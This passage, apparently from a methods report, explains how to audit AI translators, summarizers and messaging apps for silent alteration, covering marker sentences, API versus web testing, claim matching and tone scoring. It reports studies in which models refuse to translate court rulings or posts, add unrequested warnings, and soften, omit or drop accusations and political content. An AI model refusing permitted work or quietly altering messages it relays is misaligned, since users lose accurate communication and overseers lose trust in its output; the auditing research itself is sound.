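A marker sentence is one that the auditor adds to a message because it is easy to recognize in the delivered text. For example, the tenant could add "The boiler shows error code E-47." A plain text search can find "E-47" in thousands of delivered messages, and the code will usually look the same in Portuguese and English. This restores some of the simplicity of the web tripwire, which could compare pages character by character.

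If the code is missing, the intermediary probably dropped the sentence containing it. That may be reasonable in a summary, so the auditor puts the same sentence in the same position in the target and control messages and compares how often the intermediary keeps it. She can also put the code inside the accusation, as in "Mr Doyle has ignored error code E-47." But the intermediary could soften this to "Mr Doyle is looking into error code E-47" and keep the code, so a marker is good at detecting omission but nearly useless for detecting softening.

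A qualifying word can be a marker too. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent fits the original but contradicts the edited version. The auditor can plant words like "roughly" and check whether the delivered text rules out anything the original allowed.

AI Forensics wrote more than 70,000 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, each with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the ambiguity, but Apple's model attached the pronoun to one person in 77% of cases, and AI Forensics found that 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. With this design, the auditor knows the right answer in advance, but people may rarely write such sentences. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender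 biases* called this the biggest flaw in the research.

### The repeat task

In the repeat task, the auditor asks a system to return a text unchanged, so any difference is an alteration. The auditor doesn't have to allow for translation or shortening, and an ordinary program can find the differences. AI Watchman, the monitoring system in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), uses this task with Wikipedia pages on social issues.

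Models also make copying mistakes. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to reproduce long strings made of two symbols and to convert lists of measurements into computer code. All failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. Exact repetition within a string made mistakes more likely. The researchers think that a model finds its place by looking for similar passages nearby, and loses its place when several look alike.

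They chose those strings to be difficult, and a letter about a broken boiler contains far less repetition. Still, a line missing from a long table or a repetitive legal notice is weak evidence of moderation. The auditor should keep her texts short and varied, and as a control, she should also give the system a harmless text that is equally long and repetitive.

The repeat task is also limited because most AI intermediaries aren't used to repeat messages. A model could copy "Mr Doyle has done nothing" perfectly and still soften it when translating. A translation button or a notification summary doesn't take instructions, so the auditor can use the repeat task only on the underlying model or on a product with a chat window.

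### Obtaining both texts

An auditor also needs a way to send the test messages and collect the results. The cheapest way is usually the model's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model without using the finished product.

| Route | Realism | Cost | Consent and terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's API | Low: leaves out the product's own instructions, filters and memory | Low | Involves nobody's private messages |
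| Finished product, one account | Fairly high, but with invented messages | High if people type them in | The company may forbid automation |
| Two test accounts | Higher, since the message also travels to a recipient | High, especially if each account needs a phone | The company may restrict test accounts |
| Messages donated by users | Highest | High, because of recruitment and privacy work | Sender and recipient should both agree |

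The difference in cost is large. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports spending 5,104 euros to collect and classify more than 700,000 replies, or less than a cent each. The team reached the commercial models through APIs and ran others on its own servers. Most of the money went on electricity and cooling for those servers.

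Testing a finished product is slower. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) built a tool that types prompts into chatbots' web pages. They limited it to 150 queries every three hours and paused for two hours whenever a company rate-limited them. At that pace, 700,000 queries would take more than a year and a half. They warn that companies' terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research, which could create legal or practical problems for anyone who repeats the study.

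One account is enough when the same person can see both texts, as with a translation button. If the app rewrites messages in transit, the auditor needs an account at each end, as Citizen Lab had on WeChat. Her accounts may be unusual because they are new, have no contacts and send only complaints about boilers. If the app uses a user's history, it may treat her differently from the tenant.

Donated messages solve that problem and are the only one of the four routes that can show how often alteration happens in ordinary life. An iPhone owner can supply both the notification and Apple's summary of it, but the friend who wrote the message hasn't agreed to take part. Asking every sender for consent is slow, and removing names and addresses may remove the detail that caused the alteration. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, which would make alteration look more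 common than it is.

A donated message has no matched control. The auditor can create a matched pair by replacing the private details, writing a second version that differs only in the feature under test, and sending both versions through test accounts. These messages at least sound like something a person wrote for a purpose other than testing an app.

Some laws give researchers a right to data from platforms, but this data isn't always a substitute for examining the product itself. Wang and colleagues cite earlier audits showing that such data may not match what users see.

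Test messages can do harm. The NDSS statements included slurs and a question about bullying someone into suicide, so the researchers obtained approval from their university's ethics board before showing them to the native speakers who checked the translations. They also opted out of having the statements used to train models where companies allowed it, and limited the speed of their queries to avoid overloading the services. An auditor of private messaging should also send invented accusations against real people only to accounts she controls.

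### Why the API can give the wrong answer

Most audits use the API because it is cheap. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that even most evaluations of AI health advice use the API, although patients use the chatbot, which may have different instructions and remember earlier conversations.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice between the API and the web page matters. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical questions through both, within seconds of each other, to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They switched off memory and, where possible, web search. They opened a new chat for every question and ran each question five times. Answers through the API were right 3.4 percentage points more often on average, and repeated runs agreed 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the web page.

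A gap like this distorts an audit when it varies by subject. If the product softened every message by three points more than the API, both averages would rise equally and *D* would stay the same. In this study, the gap did vary. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.7 points better through the API overall, but 28.4 points better on a test of whether it sides with whoever is asking. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better on the web page. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers on the web page, so some of the gap could come from different models.

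The researchers also tried to make the API behave like the web page. They added instructions that had circulated publicly as the chatbots' own, but the average absolute gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect. An auditor therefore can't count on reproducing a web chatbot by adjusting the API's instructions and settings.

Other comparisons between the API and the web version found differences in both directions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations with two ChatGPT models about conspiracies and delusions. Human assistants copied the messages for the web version by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as on the web, while GPT-5 showed slightly less through the API. OpenAI offers these API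 models specifically so that people can test how the chat product behaves.

A chatbot's API and web versions can also diverge over time, so an auditor who tests only the API can miss a change on the web. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored chatbots on how far they validated pseudoscience. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had dropped to 5.5, with thirteen runs at zero and two at 40 or more.

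The study most closely related to censorship is *Dual Standards* by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026). In one week of October 2025, the researchers sent 100 sensitive statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other topics to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the web page. The web pages blocked automation, so they entered the 200 web messages by hand. Two of the researchers and two judge models then compared each pair of replies and judged which was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious.

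| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The paper concludes that the web versions are consistently more restrictive. All three rows lean that way, but the human result for Gemini is a six-to-four split over ten statements, which could easily be chance. A separate classifier, which scored each reply on its own, found the opposite for Gemini, counting 89% of the API replies and 78% of the web replies as moderated. For ChatGPT it agreed with the judges, counting 26% of the API replies and 86% of the web replies as moderated.

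Length may explain part of the disagreement. ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies, which leaves more room for warnings that a judge might count as moderation. The researchers also acknowledge that they included no harmless statements. If the web version adds the same warnings to a statement about gardening, the difference isn't specific to sensitive subjects. Harmless statements would have let them calculate *D*, with the gap between web and API as the change.

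So the study is decent evidence that the two routes give different replies, but weak evidence about which is more restrictive. Like the other comparisons here, it also covers only chatbots that answer people. Nobody seems to have compared the API and the finished product for an app that relays messages between people, where a filter in the product could matter even more.

AI Forensics produced its figures with developer tools rather than the finished feature. The figures also apply to an older system, because Apple has since introduced a third generation of its models.

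### Location and language

In their NDSS study, Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether the same statement gets a different reply in another country or language. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements, translated them into 13 languages and sent a selection to 15 models. They reached eight of the models online through VPNs, which made their requests appear to come from 12 countries. They counted open refusals as hard moderation and used "soft moderation" for restricting content by evasion, omission or dilution, such as changing the subject or burying the answer under warnings.

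Moderation rates differed clearly by language. Models softly moderated 24.9% of Zulu prompts and 14.3% of German ones. German had the most open refusals, at 13.3%, so a test that counted only refusals would have made it look like the most restricted language. Soft moderation and refusals together affected 33.8% of Zulu prompts, 27.6% of German prompts and 22.4% of Portuguese prompts, the lowest rate. Google Translate produced the Zulu statements, and DeepL produced most of the others. Native speakers checked the translations and made only minor edits, but awkward wording could still explain some of the difference between languages.

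The averages for countries are less reliable. Russia had the highest rate, 33.0% against a global average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models answered requests from Russia. One of them was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated more than any other model in the study. Only DeepSeek answered requests from Cuba and Iran. A country can therefore look restrictive because of which companies serve it, even if no model behaves differently there.

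Comparing a single model across countries avoids this. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics in over 50% of requests from India, about 35% of those from Germany and about 29% of those from Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant, though the researchers sent each query only once and couldn't say what caused the difference.

They also compared DeepSeek's online service with a copy of the same model on their own server. The online version used soft moderation in 26.8% of replies and the copy in 23.2%. The paper's abstract reports the two figures the wrong way round. The gap was much wider on statements about religion in China, where the online version used soft moderation in 41.4% of replies and the copy in about 24%.

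All these rates depend on a broad definition of moderation. When someone wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini answered that it strongly disagreed. The researchers' classifier counted this as soft moderation, but two judge models did not, and many readers would call it an ordinary reply. If a translator did this to a message between two people, it would be a serious alteration, but we can't tell from the study whether a translator would.

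A test should use the same product people use, from where they use it. For the tenant, that means sending a Portuguese letter through the building's own app, from a tenant's account to an owner's account. A test in English through the underlying model's API could miss the alteration.

A test's location depends on the account as well as the network connection. A VPN changes the apparent location of a request but not the country where the user opened the account. WeChat's filtering depended on the phone number behind the account, so a researcher with a Canadian number and a Chinese VPN would not have been testing what users with Chinese numbers experience. Local volunteers can provide the right kind of account, but in some countries sending political test messages could endanger them. A less realistic test is better in those cases.

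The API is still useful for deciding what to test by hand. An auditor could run 5,000 matched pairs through it, pick the 50 with the largest differences and enter those in the finished product. This would miss any alteration that only the product makes, so she should also enter 50 pairs chosen at random from the ones that looked harmless.

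## Finding omitted, added and changed claims

Once the auditor has both versions of a message, she needs to find out where their meaning differs. To do this, she breaks both texts into claims, which are statements that could each be true or false, and works out what happened to each one:

1. She splits both texts into claims, replacing words like "he" and "it" with the person or thing they stand for.
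2. She pairs each claim in the original with the closest claim in the delivered text.
3. She marks each original claim as kept, missing or changed. If a delivered claim has no partner, she marks it as added.
4. She sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, after hiding the name or country under test so that it can't influence them.

Suppose one of the tenant's neighbors sends the building's owner this message:

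> The lift has been broken since 3 March. My father uses a wheelchair and cannot leave the flat. Mr Doyle promised a repair and then cancelled it. I have kept his emails. If the lift is not working by Monday, I will go to the housing tribunal.

The app delivers this:

> The lift has been out of order since 3 March. My father uses a wheelchair and can't leave the flat. I have kept Mr Doyle's emails. If the lift isn't working by Monday, I may go to the housing tribunal.

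| Claim in the original | Closest claim in the delivered text | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lift has been broken since 3 March | The lift has been out of order since 3 March | Kept |
| The writer's father uses a wheelchair | The same | Kept |
| The father cannot leave the flat | The same | Kept |
| Mr Doyle promised a repair | None | Missing |
| Mr Doyle cancelled the repair | None | Missing |
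| The writer has kept Mr Doyle's emails | The same | Doubtful |
| If the lift is not working by Monday, the writer will go to the housing tribunal | The writer may go to the housing tribunal | Changed |

The claim about the emails is a doubtful case. In the original message, the emails are evidence that Mr Doyle broke a promise, but from the altered message the owner can't tell why anyone would keep them. The claim is still there but no longer supports anything, so a person should decide how to mark it.

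The measured loss depends on whether the auditor counts sentences or claims. The app dropped one of five sentences (20%) but two of seven claims (29%). Either unit is fine if the auditor chooses it before the test and uses it for both target and control messages.

She can do all this by hand for a few dozen messages but needs software for thousands. Most available tools are good at one step and poor at another.

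### Matching sentences

The usual tool for pairing sentences is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text. Sentences about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?*, Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr used embeddings to find passages missing from Chinese editions of foreign books. Publishers often make these cuts themselves for fear of punishment, and many authors have learned of them only long after publication.

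The researchers' program first translates the Chinese edition back into English with Google's translation service. It compares every translated paragraph with every paragraph of the original, ignores pairs below a similarity threshold, and picks the set of one-to-one matches with the highest total similarity. It then matches the sentences within each pair of paragraphs in the same way. It flags an unmatched sentence as a possible cut and a poorly matched one as a possible alteration, and a person checks the flags.

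The team tried this on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. The Chinese edition lacked 5 paragraphs and 31 sentences. Fourteen of the missing sentences were about Gao Xingjian (the 2000 Nobel laureate in literature), six were about the Cultural Revolution, four were about the Tiananmen massacre and one was about book censorship. The researchers counted a sentence once for each topic it covered, and 31 is the total of those counts, so the number of different sentences may be slightly lower.

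The paper gives no accuracy figures. People checked only the sentences that the program flagged, so the study can't show how many cuts the program missed. The paper describes one cause of false alarms. If a translator splits a sentence in two, one half takes the only available match and the program reports the other half as missing. The researchers suggest joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbor and checking whether the similarity rises.

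Embeddings are much worse at showing whether two matched sentences agree. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about funding for Fulbright scholars had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" also have very similar embeddings.

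Changes of certainty are just as easy to miss. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote chest X-ray reports. Tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) that "could be" there became ones that "may be present" and finally "are present", while average similarity scores for the reports stayed high. The neighbor's "I will go to the housing tribunal" and the altered "I may go to the housing tribunal" would probably have almost identical embeddings, which helps match them in step 2 but doesn't help with step 3.

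### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "I will go to the tribunal" entails "I may go to the tribunal", but not the other way round. Testing a matched pair of claims for entailment in both directions therefore shows whether and how the claim changed.

| Does the original entail the delivered claim? | Does the delivered text entail the original claim? | Mark |
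| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | No | Changed: weaker ("will" to "may") |
| No | Yes | Changed: stronger ("may" to "will") |
| No | No | Changed in substance, or a bad match |

If an original claim has no matching claim in the delivered text, the auditor can test whether the text as a whole entails it. The auditor can also use this test to find claims that a translator has split across two sentences.

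Programs called natural language inference models can run such tests with little compute, but complaints often contain the kinds of statements they handle badly. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that they may treat an accusation as a fact, or an anticipated event as one that happened. Words shared between two texts also mislead them, and one model gave a high entailment score to the unfinished sentence "Bar is at". A model with these weaknesses might score "Mr Doyle promised a repair" as entailing that he repaired the lift.

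General-purpose language models have trouble with "may" and "must" too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 of them on 14,320 questions about such words, and most leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Asked whether a claim was kept, a model that leans towards "yes" would miss the neighbor's weakened threat, while one that leans towards "no" would report changes that weren't made. Before using a model, the auditor should test it on pairs with known answers, half "yes" and half "no".

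### Questions and back-translation

She can also have a model answer the same questions from each text and compare the answers. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed this method for people who can't read the language they are translating into. A model extracts facts from the original, an entailment test discards facts that don't follow from it, and a second model writes questions about the rest. The second model answers each question from the original, and again from the translation after a program has turned it back into the original language. The score is the average similarity of the two answers over all *N* questions:

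*Score* = (1/*N*) × Σ similarity(answer from original, answer from back-translation)

The team planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information from English into five languages. Misspelled translations scored 0.815 on average and translations with a reversed meaning scored 0.496, on a measure of shared words where identical answers score 1. The method can therefore separate harmless mistakes from serious ones.

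Questions can miss a change in certainty, though. "What will the writer do if the lift isn't working by Monday?" gets the answer "go to the housing tribunal" from both versions of the neighbor's message. The auditor needs another question, such as whether the writer has definitely decided to go. She should also read the individual answers, because one wrong answer out of seven still leaves an average of 0.86. She also has to write questions about the delivered text to find any sentences added to it.

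Reading the answers also seems to help ordinary users. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people judged which translations were safe to share. Those who saw a table of questions and answers decided more accurately than those who saw highlighted errors, by about 10 points for one type of translation and 14 for the other.

Back-translation, which both *AskQE* and the book study rely on, can hide the change an auditor is looking for, because the program that translates the text back may infer the meaning of a garbled sentence and repair it. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews earlier research on this problem, including a bad translation of "tit for tat" whose back-translation was perfect. In a study of 52 users, back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. However, it helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than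 automatic quality scores did.

Ki and colleagues found that planted omissions were still identifiable in 83% of back-translations from Tagalog, 87% from Spanish, 88% from Hindi and 90% from French. Back-translation is therefore good enough for choosing which messages to examine, but an audit that relied on it entirely would miss roughly one omission in eight.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation for this purpose on 3,000 English translations of passages in Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the 20% with the worst back-translation scores would have caught 139 major errors (67%). A simpler score without back-translation would have caught 147, including 128 of the same errors.

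An auditor should also avoid using the service under test to translate a text back. Baidu and Tencent applied their censorship rules to what users typed as well as to the translation, so translating back with either could remove another sentence.

### Judge models and missing claims

A judge model can do the whole comparison at once. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* reports one trial in which ChatGPT correctly identified a sentence missing from a translation, but larger tests are less encouraging.

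*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of it removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed deletions and false reports. When the researchers added lines to the poems instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5. Putting a visible marker at each gap improved detection by 35.7% on average.

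These models are old now, and a simple program can find lines deleted from an exact copy. But newer research found the same weakness in a task where no simple program would work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation company Composo tested judges on medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, identical except for one planted error, and had each judge score both notes against the transcript. The judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%).

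The researchers think this happens because the judge can look up an added fact in the transcript, but an omission gives it nothing to look up. They got better results with the claim-by-claim procedure, in which a model lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both mostly failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor may not want to count that as an omission, since the reader still learns the fact.

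Telling a judge to try harder doesn't have the same effect. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The smallest model caught 71% of wrongly included answers but only 10% of missing ones. The largest caught 38% of missing answers but proposed more than five unsupported additions per already correct list.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Omissions were no harder to spot than other errors. The physicians were reviewing entire messages. Looking for a single claim in a short text is easier, which is another reason to split messages into claims first.

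Reviewers also need written rules if they weight claims by importance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without such rules, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written grading guide, agreement was 0.66, although the models and the set of details were also different.

### How rewriting hides a changed claim

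Judges do better on changed claims than on missing ones, but most tests make the change unusually easy to see, because in a real message the intermediary also rewrites everything around it. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Aliaksei Kaliutau tested whether this rewriting matters by planting one change in each of 80 short English passages. Forty altered modality (such as "may" to "will"), 29 altered frequency or quantity ("some" to "all") and 11 altered precision ("roughly" to "exactly").

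Each judge saw the passage under three conditions. In the first, the planted change was the only difference from the original. In the second, another model had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In the third, the judge saw the same reworded passage along with a short checklist. Under the checklist, the judge had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause, and reject a passage if its certainty had changed, even if the gist was the same.

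A false approval is a judge's verdict that a passage kept its meaning when the meaning had changed. The table shows how many of the usable verdicts were false approvals.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
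| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No passage changed in the opposite direction. The checklist then cut false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

Sometimes a judge mentioned the change and approved the passage anyway. In one passage, the claim that we "often" mistake familiarity for understanding became a claim that we "always" do. DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same version when given the checklist. An auditor can find some of these cases by asking for a list of differences as well as a verdict.

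The result is fairly solid despite some gaps. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau set in advance, mostly because too many judge calls returned no usable answer. But even if every missing answer had gone against the finding, all eight effects would have been in the same direction.

The rewriting model's own mistakes complicate the results more. A review of 24 reworded passages found a possible change of meaning besides the planted one in 20 of them. These extra changes affect the checklist result, because a judge may have rejected a passage for one of them and still missed the planted change. They don't explain why the judges approved more passages, since they gave the judges more reasons to reject them.

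The checklist could also make judges too strict. The only harmless edit in the test was a change to a heading, and GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of 77 passages with that edit. Kaliutau didn't test honest paraphrases of a whole passage. A judge that rejected all such paraphrases would be useless for an audit, because nearly every delivered message is a paraphrase or a translation.

Errors like these can hide a difference between target and control messages. Suppose the building's app changes a claim in 40% of complaints about Mr Doyle and 20% of complaints about others, and also rewords the complaints about Mr Doyle more heavily. If Qwen made errors at the same rates as it did without the checklist, it would miss about 35% of the changes in the heavily reworded complaints and almost none in the others. The auditor would measure 26% and 20%, and the difference *D* would shrink from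 20 points to 6.

She should therefore test her judge on messages like the ones the app delivers. She can plant known changes in thoroughly reworded letters, mix in faithful paraphrases, and count the changes the judge misses and the paraphrases it wrongly rejects. If she does this separately for target and control messages, she can also correct her results for the judge's errors.

### What a summary may leave out

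A summary of the neighbor's message has to leave out most of the message's seven claims, so a missing claim isn't evidence of anything by itself. A human summary wouldn't be a reliable standard for the auditor either. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note differed from its transcript in some important way. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in one of the two collections they used.

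The auditor can still compare what happens to the same claim in matched pairs. She sends the message about Mr Doyle and a copy about the invented Mr Nolan, and collects 100 summaries of each. The results might look like this:

| Claim | Kept when the message names Mr Doyle | Kept when it names Mr Nolan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lift is broken | 98% | 97% |
| The father cannot leave the flat | 61% | 58% |
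| The manager cancelled a promised repair | 12% | 49% |
| The writer will go to the tribunal | 44% | 41% |

On average, the summaries keep 54% of these claims in one version and 61% in the other, but they keep the accusation against the manager four times as often when he isn't Mr Doyle. They keep the other claims slightly more often in the Doyle version, perhaps because leaving out the accusation makes room for them. An auditor who counted only the total number of missing claims could easily overlook this pattern.

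### Refusals and omissions in translation

Translators have less reason than summarizers to leave things out, but the rules for what they should preserve still vary. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compared four collections of translated social media posts and found that the human translators had followed different instructions about slang, hashtags and repeated letters. Without special instructions, the model Gemma 2 tended to drop usernames at the start of a post and to replace swearing with milder words. It turned one vulgar French complaint about waking up into "a rough awakening". An auditor has to decide before the test which of these changes to count.

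Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to translate the posts. In one collection, it refused 3% of them without special instructions and up to 8% when Nishimwe and colleagues added translation guidelines, which included keeping the swearing. Training a model for translation seems to reduce refusals. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a model tuned for translation refused toxic text less often than Llama 3 in every language tested.

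Refusals can also depend on the target language of a translation. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings to translate, mostly about sexual offences. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses similar models to draft translations. The table shows how often three of the five tested models refused or added a warning, by target language.

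| Model and behavior | German | French | Italian | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 refused | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS refused | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 added a warning | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

Another model, Qwen3, did neither, so translating such material doesn't have to lead to refusals. Gemma's warnings are added claims, but a test that counted only refusals would have made it look nearly perfect, because it almost never refused. The researchers point out that court staff could take the warnings as attempts to influence how they see a case.

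Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the translation. Repeating an identical request sometimes gave a different result.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models had sanitized the text, which is much closer to silent alteration. They abandoned this because their three judge models scored it inconsistently, although the same judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals. The reported rates therefore cover the changes a reader would notice most easily.

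The target language can have an arbitrary effect on whether a translation is blocked. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski et al., 2025) gives an older example from March 2024, when a model was given the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to translate. It produced a correct Polish translation, but a content filter blocked the Czech one, so an auditor who tested only English to Polish would have missed the failure. Such failures were rare in the paper's tests, where GPT-3.5 returned empty results for 0.55% of translations and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%.

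These studies mostly concern violence, sex and swearing. Recent research on political omission has looked at chatbots' answers instead of translations. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek openly blocked only 12, but its answers often left out material from its displayed reasoning, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how different models describe political figures, and warns that a model may decline to answer simply because it lacks information about the person.

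A translator doesn't have that excuse, because the original contains every fact it needs to pass on. An audit of political omission in AI translation would therefore be easier to interpret, but there doesn't seem to be one from 2025 or 2026. Citizen Lab's 2024 tests of five translation services are still the most direct evidence. For summaries, the closest study is by Zahraei and colleagues, who found almost no difference in faithfulness between opposing claims on disputed political questions. They checked only whether each summary reported the main claim correctly, so a model could have passed while dropping the evidence for one side.

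## Measuring softened tone and shifted positions

An intermediary can keep every claim in a message and still change how forceful the message is or which side it takes. Suppose the building's owner replaces the night caretaker with an app, and a resident writes:

> The app is cheaper for you, but it leaves my father with nobody to ring at night. That is a bloody disgrace.

The owner might receive either of these versions:

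> **A.** The app is cheaper for you, but it leaves my father with nobody to ring at night. That is a little disappointing.

> **B.** The app leaves my father with nobody to ring at night, and that is a bloody disgrace, but it is cheaper for you.

A claim-by-claim comparison would mark both facts as kept in both versions. Version A has lost its anger but still objects to the app. Version B is as angry as the original, but it ends on the owner's best argument and sounds like grudging acceptance. The auditor therefore needs separate scores for tone and position. Researchers commonly use four kinds of score:

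| Score | What it measures | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered category | How offensive the wording is, on a short ranked list | Falls | Stays the same |
| Toxicity | How likely the text is to contain profanity or abuse | Falls | Stays the same |
| Sentiment | How negative or positive the feeling is | Moves towards neutral | Changes little |
| Position | Which side the text takes, from 0 (against) to 1 (for) | Changes little | Rises |

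### Ordered categories

The simplest way to score tone is to have people sort sentences into ranked categories. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) used four: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). Derogatory sentences insult or demean someone, and taboo sentences use profane or obscene language.

The team collected 599 expressions from dictionaries, many of them slurs, and found up to 45 sentences containing each one in a large collection of web text. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase all 23,347 sentences three times each, without asking it to soften them. Only 232 of the 70,041 outputs (0.3%) were refusals.

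To look for quieter changes, the researchers drew a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics labeled the sentences without knowing which were paraphrases, and the team obtained labels for 2,269 of them. For originals at level *c*, the average shift is:

*Δ*(*c*) = (1/*M*) × Σ (level of paraphrase − *c*)

*M* is the number of paraphrases of those originals, and the sum covers all of them. Suppose two derogatory sentences have three paraphrases each, at levels 1, 2 and 3 for the first sentence and 2, 2 and 3 for the second. The differences from level 3 add up to −5, so the average shift is −5/6, or about −0.83.

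| Level of original | Average shift | Paraphrases at the same level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| 2. Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| 3. Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| 4. Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% |

Derogatory sentences fell by almost one level on average and taboo sentences by almost two. About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal.

To guard against labeling errors, Ferrara and colleagues compared each move with its opposite, such as taboo to informal with informal to taboo. Taboo is the top of this scale, so careless labeling alone could make taboo sentences seem to get milder. Random errors should produce roughly as many moves in each direction, but the actual moves were far too lopsided for chance to explain (*p* < 0.0001).

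It is harder to say how much of the softening was avoidable, because the study has no human paraphrases for comparison. A paraphrase must use different words, and a slur may have no equally offensive synonym, so a careful person might also have chosen something milder. An auditor could control for this with a matched pair of messages that aim the same insult at Mr Doyle and at the invented Mr Nolan, since the shortage of synonyms would affect both equally.

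Software couldn't safely replace the human raters. Six open language models labeled the same sentences and agreed with the experts only 35% to 52% of the time, and the best conventional classifier reached 55%. All six models' labels showed derogatory and taboo sentences becoming milder, but their estimates of the taboo shift ranged from −0.60 to −2.33, so the automated labels were more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

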